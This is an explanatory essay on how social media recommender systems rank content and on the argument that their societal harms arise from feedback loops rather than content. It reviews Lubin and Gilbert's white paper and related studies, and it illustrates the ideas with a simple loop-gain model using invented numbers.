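# Why the harms of recommender systems to society may lie in feedback loops rather than in content

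## What is a recommender system, and what feeds back into it?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will react to them. The items can be posts, videos, advertisements, films or shoes. The Digital Services Act, which sets the European Union's rules for online platforms, defines the term more broadly. It covers any automated or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information or to set its order and prominence, including in search results (text reproduced in Prighter's *General Provisions*). *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) also counts navigation apps and chatbots. Most of the argument over harm to society, though, concerns social media feeds.

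Amazon launched the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Social media companies adopted recommenders only in the 2010s. Before that, a Facebook or Twitter feed showed posts from accounts the user followed and, later, posts those accounts shared. Following matters much less on TikTok's For You feed, where the software can pick videos from strangers. TikTok reports more than a billion monthly users.

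Users react to each item a recommender system selects, and their reactions influence what it selects later. According to one argument, the worst effects of recommender systems on society come from this cycle and would persist even if every post were acceptable. That argument depends on how the cycle works in practice.

### From upload to prediction

Suppose a bicycle mechanic uploads a clip to TikTok on how to patch a tyre. The clip first goes through moderation. TikTok uses automated systems and human reviewers to remove videos that break its Community Guidelines, and it keeps others out of the For You feed because they do not suit a broad audience. The recommender picks only from the videos that pass.

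Suppose a viewer, Ana, opens such an app. The pool is far too large for the app to make a careful prediction about every item, so it first narrows the pool with a quicker step. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes this step for reels, Facebook's short videos. The system collects reels from accounts that Ana follows, reels that resemble ones she has recently interacted with, and reels from accounts similar to those. A lightweight model then keeps roughly 10 to 100 of them. The mechanic's clip has a fair chance of being kept if Ana has been watching repair videos.

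Further models predict what Ana will do with each remaining reel. Meta lists ten of the main predictions, including how long she will watch, whether she will finish the reel, like it or hide it, and whether she will go on to the next one. Narayanan summarises the method as predicting Ana's behaviour from what people like her did when they came across similar videos. The predictions rely mostly on past behaviour. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. A new clip has no reactions yet, so the system relies at first on its description and other content, then more on behaviour as viewers react.

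These recorded reactions, such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing, are called engagement. Companies have larger aims, such as advertising revenue and users who keep returning, but they cannot trace those aims back to the choice of one video at one moment. Engagement data is available immediately for every item, so companies use it as a proxy, though a rough one. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey of how well viewers thought the video they had just seen matched their interests. The company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2 percent, and Meta now uses its output alongside the older signals to rank videos.

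### The score

Each video now has a row of predictions attached to it, and the system needs one number to sort by. The code that X (2026) published for its For You feed shows the usual solution, a weighted sum:

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the predicted probability that the viewer takes a particular action, such as liking the post, and w₁ is the weight the company gives that action. On X, likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to annoy the viewer ranks lower.

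Take three invented videos and invented weights.

| | Finishes | Likes | Comments | Shares | Hides | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight* | 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 | −50 | |
| Quarrel between a cyclist and a driver | 55% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.6% | 1.15 |
| Cat asleep in a bicycle basket | 65% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.05 |
| Tyre repair | 50% | 6% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.2% | 1.00 |

The sum for the quarrel is 0.55 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 1.15. It ranks first because comments count for so much, even though Ana is three times as likely to hide it as either of the other videos and less likely to like it. With Ana and the videos unchanged, halving the weight on comments from 20 to 10 changes the order to cat (1.00), tyre repair (0.95), quarrel (0.85).

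Platforms often adjust the weights that their ranking formulas give to different kinds of engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* In the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5, according to Narayanan's reconstruction, which is based partly on documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The choice of goal also affects what a feed recommends. Edelson (2025) observes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that people tend to stop sooner after an intense experience, good or bad, so platforms that maximise viewing time tend to recommend calmer material.

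Platforms adjust the sorted list and add advertisements before showing it as the feed. TikTok replaces videos that are too similar, for instance because they use the same sound. X lowers the scores of posts from an author who already appears in the list. Despite such differences, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found the same three stages at Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube: select candidates, rank them, and assemble the feed.

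### What comes back

Ana watches the quarrel to the end and types a comment. The platform records both, as well as what she skips. TikTok shows one video at a time until the viewer swipes, and Edelson, Haugen and McCoy point out that this design lets the platform measure very precisely how long each viewer will put up with each video.

These records change the feed at two speeds. The fast change needs no retraining, because Ana's recent reactions are inputs to the next round of predictions. Meta's description of Facebook Reels lists ten predictions, all of which use the reels that a viewer has recently liked, watched, shared or commented on. The slower change comes when a company retrains its models on its users' accumulated reactions. Ana's comment then affects, very slightly, what strangers see. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) notes that this retraining can happen with little or no human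 oversight. A guide for judges in the *STRIPED Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole cycle into four steps: input, modelling, output and feedback.

However, the record includes Ana's reactions only to the videos that the system showed her. Those reactions also depend on each video's placement as well as her taste, because people pay more attention to videos near the top of a feed. Narayanan lists separating the two among the field's standing technical problems.

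A cycle like this, in which a system's output changes its later input, is a feedback loop. In reinforcing feedback, a change leads to further change in the same direction. For example, passers-by take the queue outside a bakery as a sign of good bread and join it, and the longer queue attracts more people. In balancing feedback, the response counteracts the original change. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating off when a room grows too warm and on again when it cools.

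Feeds contain both feedback that amplifies a change and feedback that counters it. Ana's comment on one quarrel raises the predicted chance that she will comment on another, which raises the next quarrel's score. Her boredom, the hide button, the negative weights and TikTok's similarity check all counter this effect. The outcome depends on the loop gain, the fraction of a small change that returns after one trip round the loop. Reinforcement can amplify any interest, so the same process can also turn a casual interest in bicycles into a feed full of excellent repair lessons.

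### Three loops

The most familiar loop is between the user and the ranking. Costello and colleagues compare it to a grocery shop that rearranges its shelves around each customer, so that the candy aisle grows for anyone who lingers in it. The system may be learning what the user already liked, or the repeated exposure may be changing what the user likes. A log of the user's clicks can look the same in both cases.

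Creators form another loop with the ranking. Say the mechanic's tyre clip reaches 400 people, and a clip of an angry customer reaches 40,000. The mechanic then has a reason to film more angry customers. If enough mechanics do the same, the pool of candidate videos changes for everyone, including viewers who never watched the first angry customer clip. Viewers can also become creators. One of the predictions in Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* is whether a viewer will reuse a reel's audio in a reel of her own.

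The loop between company targets and product design is slower and harder to see from outside. Companies set growth targets, such as daily users or time spent, and judge product changes by them. Engineers run an A/B test, in which they give a proposed change to a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. If the target measure improves, they have good reason to keep the change. The new design alters what people do, and the company uses data on that behaviour to make its next decision. *What Makes TikTok Tick* summarises an internal document, leaked to The New York Times, that gives TikTok's primary goal as adding daily active users, chiefly by increasing time spent in the app and repeat visits. Meta ran the same kind of test on its survey model with more than 10 million users, and reported that engagement rose, more people kept coming back and survey ratings improved.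 Companies also use such tests for decisions other than ranking, such as how many notifications to send.

### Where moderation sits

Content moderation reviews items one at a time against written rules and removes or restricts some of them. It happens mostly before ranking, as it did with the mechanic's clip, although platforms check again later. Instagram filters out reels that may break its guidelines before it computes the final scores, and X removes spam and gore after it has selected the posts. Users can also report a video at any time.

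Moderators and their software remove content quickly and in large volumes. TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5 percent of uploads, and automated systems detected and took down 178,014,154 of them, IT-Online reports. The company reinstated 8,838,710 videos after further review, equal to about 5 percent of removals. It acted before any user complained in 99.3 percent of cases and within 24 hours in 94.4 percent, according to ITWeb Africa's *TikTok removes 885,000 Kenya videos*. TikTok told a committee of the British parliament that 85.5 percent of the content it removed in the third quarter of 2024 had received no views (*Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session*, 2025).

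Those percentages exclude rule-breaking videos that TikTok missed. Still, removing a threat or scam before anyone sees it prevents the harm. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) consider moderation important for such acute harms, which they distinguish from structural harms that build up in a population through repeated exposure.

Platforms also have a milder tool, demotion, which leaves an item up but shows it to fewer people. Demotion makes moderation part of ranking, because the feed uses a model's estimate that a post is hateful to help decide where the post appears. The effect can be hard to predict. Narayanan simulated a post that spreads as users reshare it, and found that cutting the chance that users would see it by 10 percent hardly changed its reach, while a 20 percent cut reduced its reach tenfold.

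None of the three videos in the table breaks a rule. A moderator would approve the quarrel video as readily as the cat video, and would be right to, whether the feed later shows Ana one quarrel a month or thirty a day.

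## What is the argument that the harm lies in the loop?

Lubin and Gilbert make the argument most fully in a white paper published in June 2023. They argue that harms to whole societies, which they call structural harms, come from uncontrolled feedback, "not content itself". This feedback runs between users, the methods platforms use to distribute content, and company directives for growth.

Nathaniel Lubin and Thomas Krendl Gilbert had made a shorter case in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, with which Gilbert was then affiliated, posted a summary of the essay. According to that summary, *Social Media is Polluting Society. Content Moderation Alone Won’t Fix the Problem*, even perfectly implemented moderation would miss many problems that people usually describe as moderation failures. The essay compares social media companies to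 potential polluters and argues that their effects on the public should be measured.

### Acute and structural harm

The argument starts from the division between acute harms, which a discrete act inflicts in a short time, and structural harms, which the white paper's glossary attributes to a population's exposure over time to a "series of damaging objects or systems". Lubin and Gilbert set the two side by side in a table, which in slightly simplified form looks like this:

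| | Acute harm | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Individual items | Combined effects of a product on its users in a society |
| Examples | Harassment and threats, self-harm, copyright infringement, pornography | Discrimination, reduced belief in institutions, damage to mental health |
| Response | Moderation | Limits on the product |
| Basis for judgement | Rules | Consequences |

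Another of their tables compares two ways of governing platforms. In today's "attention economy", companies pursue users' attention, look for harm in individual outputs, and address it with rules. Lubin and Gilbert want companies to pursue population health, look for harm in outcomes, and limit how the whole system behaves.

The definition of structural harm is broader than the table suggests, because a "series of damaging objects" could simply be a series of bad posts. Two hundred videos promoting starvation diets, all against the rules, could do structural harm to the teenagers who watched them, and a good moderator could prevent it. The term describes what happens to a population, so a claim that feedback caused the harm needs separate evidence.

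### How effects on people return to the feed

The white paper's simpler diagram shows the cycle that Ana's feed went through, with moderation upstream of it.

A fuller diagram adds a slower route back to the queue, through the product's effects on people's lives. The product, including its moderation decisions, can have combined effects that nobody would notice by studying a single user or post. For example, people may compare themselves unfavourably with others or become absorbed in conspiracy theories. Such processes can worsen mental health or reduce trust across a population. People whose mood or trust has changed then use the app differently, which changes what the system queues next.

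Suppose Ana's younger sister watches videos of talented mountain bikers and feels inadequate. If the feeling makes her open the app less, the loop balances itself and the decline may stop. If it makes her open the app more, the system records the extra viewing as a success and shows her more of these videos, and she feels worse again. Lubin and Gilbert think addiction to social media follows the second pattern. They don't settle how often declining mental health increases use, and the argument depends heavily on the answer.

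A moderator who reviewed all of those videos would find nothing to remove, because each one is fine on its own. The trouble comes from the sequence, the viewer's response to it, and the system's response to her. Lubin and Gilbert therefore hold that even perfect moderation would miss such effects.

Real moderation is far from perfect, however, and some of the harm attributed to loops may come from its failings. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 practitioners from technology companies and civil society. She concluded that companies fall short partly because of exploitative labour practices, chronic underinvestment in user safety and the pressures of global scale. Lubin and Gilbert report similar weaknesses. They write that moderation at Facebook suffered badly when the pandemic sent its 15,000 contracted moderators home. Current and former employees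 also told them privately that companies could use their own AI tools for moderation but hold back for fear of losing engagement. We therefore cannot tell from the harm on today's platforms how much would remain under perfect moderation.

In one passage of the white paper, Lubin and Gilbert go further and attribute harm to a platform's size. They expect any platform that operates at the scale of a society to encourage clickbait, lifestyle branding and disinformation, even if it carries no advertising and makes no concerted effort to monopolise attention. They write that a platform's size "seems to distort how its users generate, distribute, and consume content", but they do not compare large platforms with small ones to support this. One plausible mechanism is that the most widely shared content earns a larger reward when the audience is larger, so more people imitate it.

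A more common explanation blames the business model. The Niskanen Center's *For better tech, we must think bigger than content moderation* traces the deterioration of online discourse to companies' reliance on digital advertising. If that is right, a subscription-funded network of a billion people should be much healthier than Facebook, but it should have many of the same problems if size alone distorts what people make and watch. The claim about size also fits poorly with Lubin and Gilbert's own emphasis on growth directives, because it implies that a huge company could drop its growth targets and still do the damage.

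### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that media and audiences influence each other is much older than social media. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, traces the concept of feedback loops to 1950s cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Communication researchers soon adopted it. In a model Westley and MacLean published in 1957, journalists adjust their choice of stories to audience feedback, although the feedback newsrooms received then was slow and incomplete.

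The activist Eli Pariser applied the idea to recommender systems in 2011, in the book that made the phrase "filter bubble" famous. He described a "you loop" between a user and a recommender, which could behave "like reverb from an amplifier". The filter bubble drew more attention than the loop. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) write in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that researchers spent the decade after Pariser's book looking for filter bubbles and defining them in incompatible ways. Some defined a bubble as a personal universe of information, others as a decline over time in the variety of a user's recommendations. Stray and colleagues proposed studying the loop directly, by measuring what people engage with, what they see and what they think.

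People inside the industry were coming to a similar view. Sahar Massachi, who worked on what platforms call integrity, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2021 that companies should put the design of their systems ahead of content moderation. He explained that workers like him seldom make decisions about specific posts and instead think about incentives.

Pariser's loop consists of one user and one piece of software. Lubin and Gilbert's version also includes the rest of the population and the company's goals. That makes it a better candidate for explaining harm to a society, but much harder to test, because a change in one part can affect the others in so many ways.

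The researchers who want to study loops are more cautious about harm than Lubin and Gilbert are. Stray and colleagues insist that a loop is a concern only if it changes what users think or feel. They also point out that the software controls only how engagement affects what people see. The other links in the loop depend on human psychology and on society, so even if researchers found a harmful loop, the recommender would be only partly responsible for it.

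Trilling starts by pointing out that typical models of filter bubbles, extended forward in time, predict that everyone will be fully radicalised within a short period, yet the technology has been around for years and most people are not radicals. He explains this partly by balancing feedback, in which readers who get too many sports stories click on something else and the system then offers fewer. Loops can still run out of control, and Trilling notes that researchers have linked social media dynamics to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar and to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. But he warns against treating such disasters as evidence of how loops usually behave. A reinforcing loop may last for years or settle within days, so we can infer little about how much harm it does from the fact that it exists.

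### The argument step by step

Lubin and Gilbert present their case as a long discussion rather than a proof. The reconstruction below lists the steps of their argument and the kind of support each one needs.

1. Platforms select items largely to increase engagement, and companies judge changes to their products by growth. (Empirical)
2. People's reactions change what the system later shows to them and to others. (Empirical)
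3. What the system shows changes how people feel, what they believe or what they make. (Empirical)
4. Across a population, these changes do serious damage, for instance to mental health or trust. (Empirical)
5. The damage would be much smaller if people's reactions did not influence later selections. (Empirical)
6. Much of the damage would remain if every item complied with the rules. (Empirical)
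7. Moderation acts only on items that break the rules. (A definition, which sets aside the demotion of permitted posts)
8. Therefore even perfect moderation would leave much of the damage in place. (Follows from 4, 6 and 7)
9. Society may limit a product that damages a population's health, even when no single post or person is to blame. (A moral premise)
10. Therefore limits should apply to the system as well as to items. (Follows from 5, 8 and 9)

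The companies' documents support steps 1 and 2 well. Steps 3 and 4 are disputed, and Lubin and Gilbert acknowledge that the existence of discrete harms from social media "remains highly contested".

Only step 5 places the harm in the loop. Without it, most of the other steps would apply equally well to a fashion magazine, whose legal photographs may make readers unhappy even though the publisher learns nothing from any one reader's reaction. The white paper asserts step 5 but describes no experiment that switches off the feedback and measures what happens to the harm.

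Many of the argument's steps are empirical, so evidence could disprove it without affecting some other criticisms of platforms. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes a moral objection to the unequal relationship between platforms and their users. That objection would hold even if platforms never changed anyone's behaviour. Lubin and Gilbert cannot rely on it, because they would leave companies free to maximise profit until a product meaningfully affects population health. They expect most products to pass an assessment of those effects quite easily.

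### How much does the argument claim?

People who say that the harm lies in the loop may mean claims of very different strength.

The modest claim is that loops cause some harms that moderation cannot prevent. One well-documented case would establish it. The stronger claim is that loops cause most structural harms. To support it, researchers would have to estimate how much of the damage comes from feedback and compare that with the damage from other causes, such as what users already wanted. The extreme claim is that a feed would do about the same damage whatever it contained.

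In context, the phrase "not content itself" is about the cause of structural harms, so it belongs with the stronger claim, although it sounds like the extreme claim when read alone. Elsewhere Lubin and Gilbert write more carefully that platform harms are "partially (perhaps primarily) structural, rather than acute", so a large share of harm could have nothing to do with loops. They also regard moderation as necessary, because they expect platforms to fill up with abuse and harassment without it. They want companies to keep removing child sexual abuse material and incitement to violence, and they assign even the extreme forms of radicalisation to moderators.

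Their experiments count against the extreme claim. In late 2020 and early 2021, one of the authors worked with a non-profit group to run randomised trials of messages encouraging Americans to follow public health advice on COVID-19. The most persuasive messages featured health workers, especially nurses, who described emergency rooms and the people who had made things worse by ignoring safety rules. These messages also tended to lower viewers' trust in other people. Later messages that celebrated success still persuaded viewers but did not reduce trust in the same way. In February 2021 the group tested 25 Super Bowl commercials and found that some raised trust and others lowered it.

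The white paper does not give the size of these effects on trust, and it cautions that laboratory results do not show what happens on a platform. The trials give some support to step 6, since a well-meant public health message that breaks no rule can still lower trust. But they involved no ranking and no loop. Viewers saw a single item, and its content affected their trust.

Lubin's later work has moved towards measurement and the courts. In the online magazine *Lawfare*, he argued that access to platforms' own experimental results would be a simple and powerful step towards transparency, as the Berkman Klein Center's *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results* (2023) reports. The following year, he warned in *The Atlantic* that generative AI could widen the gap between what gets views and what gets lost, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2024).

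His main follow-up is *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which has nine co-authors, including Stray. *Social Media Harm Abatement* proposes a way for courts to monitor platforms that lose or settle lawsuits over harm to children. It still describes a loop, in which algorithms and users influence each other and users influence one another. But it sorts the harms in lawsuits and legislation into four groups: harmful content, excessive use, harmful contact, and misuse of a person's information or likeness. Because content comes first in that list, the paper is hard to reconcile with the extreme claim. It also acknowledges that researchers disagree about the size and scope of the effects on children.

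### Three predictions that could fail

If the harm lies in the loop, it should persist even when every item complies with the rules. Lubin and colleagues give figures that suggest it might. Facebook reported that only 0.08 percent of views were of content that broke its policy on bullying and harassment, while 11 percent of surveyed 13- to 15-year-olds said they had been bullied within a seven-day period.

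The two numbers can't be compared directly, because 0.08 percent is a share of the items people see and 11 percent is a share of teenagers. At a rate of 0.08 percent, a teenager who sees 1,000 items a week would see 0.8 rule-breaking items on average. That could be enough for 11 percent of teenagers to report bullying even if the rules covered every case. Another figure from the same paper fits the prediction better. In a survey by Instagram, 21 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said that within seven days they had seen content that made them feel worse about themselves, and much content of that kind breaks no rule. But feeling worse after seeing a post is less serious than lasting injury, and Instagram did contain some rule-breaking content at the time.

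A proper test would follow people whose feeds contained only permitted items. If the damage disappeared, the prediction would have failed. The researchers would need to set the rules in advance, because a platform could otherwise widen them until they banned every upsetting video.

The argument also implies that *changing the ranking should change the harm even if the pool of items stays the same*. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of users access to the same posts in different orders. If both groups fared equally badly over a long period, it would be hard to blame the ranking. A difference between the groups would show that distribution matters, but content could matter too, because the groups would see different posts. The difference also would not show that a feedback loop caused the harm, because a ranking might do harm without learning from users' reactions.

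Defenders of the argument could explain away a failure here in two ways. They could say that a fixed pool removes the loop between creators and the ranking, and that this loop causes the harm. They could also appeal to the claim about size, which implies some distortion under any ranking, but they would then give up much of the case against ranking for engagement.

Finally, *effects should grow with repetition*. Stray and colleagues note that single items usually have small effects, but suggest that recurring themes may change people's thinking over the long term where one exposure does not. The definition of structural harm also requires some build-up. Trilling expects the growth to level off, because a person's attitudes can become only so extreme. Suppose each exposure moves a viewer half of the remaining distance to that limit. Ten exposures would then have only about twice the effect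 of one, and a study that began after the first week might find no growth.

Repetition can also influence people without a loop, as when someone drives past the same billboard for a year. To separate the two effects, researchers could let one group's reactions shape their feeds and give another group the same number of items from the same pool, chosen regardless of their reactions. If the effects grew equally fast in both groups, repetition alone would explain the harm.

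## How can acceptable items add up to a harmful result?

Three clips a day of talented mountain bikers would probably not harm Ana's younger sister, even if they make her feel a little inadequate, but thirty a day might. A feedback loop can take her from three to thirty, and simple algebra shows when this will happen.

### A model with two numbers

The model here is only an illustration. It uses invented numbers and describes one viewer and one theme.

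Let i₀ be the sister's starting interest in mountain biking, the interest she would have if the app never showed her any. The feed responds to her current interest by showing her clips, so that exposure equals *a* times interest. Exposure then lifts her interest above its starting level by *b* times the exposure, and the lift fades unless new clips renew it. Each trip round the loop gives

next interest = i₀ + b × (a × current interest) = i₀ + g × current interest

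where g = ab is the loop gain.

Suppose the feed shows three clips a day for each unit of interest, and each clip adds 0.3 units, giving a gain of 0.9. The sister starts with one unit and sees three clips a day. Her interest rises to 1.9 units, so she sees 5.7 clips a day, and her interest rises to 2.71. Each increase is a tenth smaller than the one before. For starting interest i₀ and gain g, the total is i₀(1 + g + g² + …), which equals i₀/(1 − g) when g is between −1 and 1. At a gain of 0.9, she ends up with ten units of interest and thirty clips a day. At a gain of 0.5, her interest would only double.

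If g is exactly 1, every round adds another i₀, and if g is above 1, each addition is larger than the last. A feed has a limited number of places, so neither kind of growth can continue forever. Once mountain biking fills them all, exposure stops rising and so does her interest. Boredom makes *b* negative. With a gain of −0.5, her interest would settle at two-thirds of its starting level.

Every clip in this model has the same small effect, and no clip has to be worse than the last. But the model doesn't show that ten units of interest would hurt anyone. A tenfold increase in the sister's interest in tyre repair, for example, might make her a good mechanic. The feedback loop can explain how large an interest becomes, but the harm it does still depends on what the interest is in.

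### Is the loop the right place to intervene?

One remedy might be a school programme that lowers the sister's starting interest, i₀, by 10 percent. Her final interest then falls by 10 percent whatever the gain, because i₀ multiplies everything else. Engineers might instead make the feed respond 10 percent less strongly, which lowers *a*. The effect on her final interest then depends heavily on the gain.

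| Gain | Final interest (× i₀) | Interest after five rounds (× i₀) | Fall if i₀ drops 10% | Fall if *a* drops 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.97 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.69 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.69 | 10% | 47% |

For a small proportional cut x in *a*, final interest falls by about x × g/(1 − g). The same cut in i₀ lowers it by x. The loop is therefore the better lever only when g/(1 − g) is greater than 1, which means a gain above one half. (For a cut as large as 10 percent, the crossover is at 0.53.)

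That comparison assumes that harm depends on interest. If harm depends on the number of clips watched, turning down the feed works better at any positive gain, because it removes clips directly as well as through the loop. At a gain of 0.2, a 10 percent cut in *a* would reduce the number of clips watched by 12 percent.

The gain also determines how well this example supports Lubin and Gilbert's claim that structural harms come from feedback. If the app stopped showing mountain biking, the sister's interest would return to i₀. The feed therefore accounts for a share g of her final interest, or 90 percent at a gain of 0.9. Part of that share doesn't depend on feedback, because a feed that ignored her reactions and kept showing her the original three clips a day would still raise her interest to 1.9 units. The rest, a share g² of her final interest, depends on the feed's response to her. That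 share is 81 percent at a gain of 0.9, 25 percent at 0.5 and 4 percent at 0.2. In this model, feedback produces most of her final interest only if the gain is above 0.71.

Content moderation can also affect the loop. If moderators remove a banned theme completely, they set *a* to zero and break the loop, whatever its gain. If they remove only a tenth of the clips, the effect depends on what the feed shows instead. Other mountain biking clips would leave *a* unchanged, while cat clips would lower it.

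So the argument depends on the gain, which researchers could in principle measure, but they would need to measure it precisely. A gain of 0.85 multiplies interest by 6.7 and a gain of 0.95 multiplies it by 20, so an estimate of 0.9 that could be off by 0.05 in either direction leaves a threefold range in the prediction.

The average gain can also understate how much interest rises. Suppose 95 of every 100 viewers have a gain of 0.2 and the other five have a gain of 0.9. Average interest rises by 69 percent, although the average gain of 0.235 would suggest a rise of only 31 percent. The five viewers with the higher gain account for 30 percent of total interest.

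### Why short trials can mislead

The more a loop amplifies, the longer it takes to reach its final level. At a gain of 0.9, the sister's interest after five rounds is 4.7 times its starting level, less than half of the eventual ten times, and it takes 21 rounds to reach 90 percent of its final level. At a gain of 0.5, it reaches 98 percent of its final level in five rounds.

How long that takes depends on the length of a round. A feed can respond to a like within minutes, but a teenager's view of her own body may take weeks to change. If a round takes a week and the gain is 0.9, a five-week trial with new users would miss more than half of the growth.

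Trials with existing users have a similar problem. Suppose the sister's interest has already reached ten units when engineers cut *a* by 10 percent. Her interest falls by 31 percent in five rounds and would eventually fall by 47 percent.

A small effect in a short trial could therefore mean a weak loop or the beginning of a strong one. In this model, researchers can tell which by measuring several times, because each increase divided by the previous one equals the gain. Real interests also fluctuate for many other reasons, so researchers would need to measure many people to see the pattern.

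### Loops that leave preferences alone

In the gain model, exposure changes what a person wants. A feedback loop can also distort a feed even when nobody's wants change, because the system learns from behaviour that its own recommendations influenced.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this with 100 users whose preferences never changed. Each user chose one item per round, based on a fairly accurate idea of what she would like and on the order of the recommendations. The researchers compared several common types of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that knew every user's true preferences. They trained each recommender once in one version and retrained it after every round in another.

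The researchers measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the one the system considered most similar, then dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. When the recommenders were trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations did. The similarity grew with each cycle, but users got no more value from what they consumed. The users who got the least value were generally those whose behaviour most resembled that of the user they were paired with.

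Nothing was wrong with any of the items, so the result fits the claim that a feedback loop can do damage without bad content. But it comes only from simulation, and the damage is a poorer match between people and items, which is much less serious than depression or lost trust. The problem may be fixable. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted recorded choices to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations, and found that this could both make users less alike and serve them better.

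Lubin and Gilbert put much of the blame on companies' growth targets. Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* that a feed can become skewed even when the platform's only goal is the user's welfare. In their model, some items provoke observable reactions more often than others. For example, a quarrel draws comments from people who enjoyed it and people who hated it, while satisfied viewers of a good tyre-repair lesson may not comment at all. The platform therefore learns about some items faster than others.

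The proof covers algorithms that, over time, do nearly as well for the user as always showing her the single best item. As an item's reaction rate rises, some of these algorithms show it more often, some less often, and some about as often as before. An engineer could thus promote or suppress quarrels by choosing between two algorithms that look equally good by the usual standard. Dai and colleagues count recommendations rather than harms, so their theorem identifies a possible cause of harm but doesn't establish how large the harm is.

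### Loops that change what people want

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or believes, caused by what the system showed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a paper from DeepMind, studies when such shifts grow without limit. In its simplest model, each showing of an item multiplies the user's interest by 1 + k and then adds a constant. This is the gain model again, with 1 + k as the gain. Interest settles if 1 + k lies between −1 and 1, and grows exponentially if k is positive.

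Jiang and colleagues also proved two theorems about interests that move partly at random. Both concern an item that the system goes on showing without end:

- Suppose there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising, and below which it always has some chance of falling. Interest will then eventually pass any limit, in the direction of obsession or of loathing, though it may come back.
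- Suppose also that no single step exceeds a fixed size and that, far from the middle, the average push is outward by at least a fixed amount. Interest will then go to one extreme and stay there.

The conditions of the first theorem are easy to meet, but its conclusion is weak. It sets no time limit, so it covers even a person whose interest nearly always drifts back to normal and would reach an extreme only once in a million years. The second theorem's conclusion is much more worrying, but it assumes that boredom is never the stronger effect at high levels of interest. Trilling's objection that most people are not radicals applies to that assumption.

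The theorems concern the user, so to see what the recommender contributes, Jiang and colleagues simulated five ways of choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. They assumed that interests would run to extremes and measured how fast this happened. Better prediction made interests move faster. They moved slowest under random selection, faster under two standard learning algorithms, and faster still when the system had perfect information about the user's current interests. The fastest system had advance information about which interests would grow or shrink most quickly and always picked those items. Every system except the random one soon narrowed its selection to the same few items.

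In this paper, a growing pool of items combined with continued random exploration did most to prevent the drift. Real platforms receive new uploads all the time, but these may not enlarge the pool in the relevant sense, because an "item" in the paper can also be a whole category, and ten thousand new mountain-biking clips all belong to one category. The paper also limits the recommender's role to speeding up or slowing down the drift, while the user's responses determine whether it occurs at all.

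### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is a mathematical study of predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. Its main example is a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The bank then retrains its model on data that the old model helped to create. A model is stable if retraining on the data it helps to create produces the same model.

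They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε × β/γ < 1

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The ratio β/γ describes the shape of the error measure and limits how strongly the best-fitting model responds when the data move. Their product, εβ/γ, limits how much of the difference between two models remains after a round of retraining, so it is equivalent to the loop gain. If it reaches 1, retraining may never settle, and in one of the paper's examples the model flips between two opposite predictions for ever.

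The theorem is proven, but it applies only where its conditions hold. Perdomo and colleagues mention recommendations as a case where predictions affect behaviour, but their simulations are of credit scoring. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions to several learners that retrain at once and to people who influence one another through a network. But according to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard convergence results still require the data to respond weakly relative to the curvature of the error measure. Applying the theorem to TikTok would therefore first require measuring how strongly its users respond.

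Stability is also no guarantee of safety. The bank's model may be perfectly stable and accurate while it drives applicants into default.

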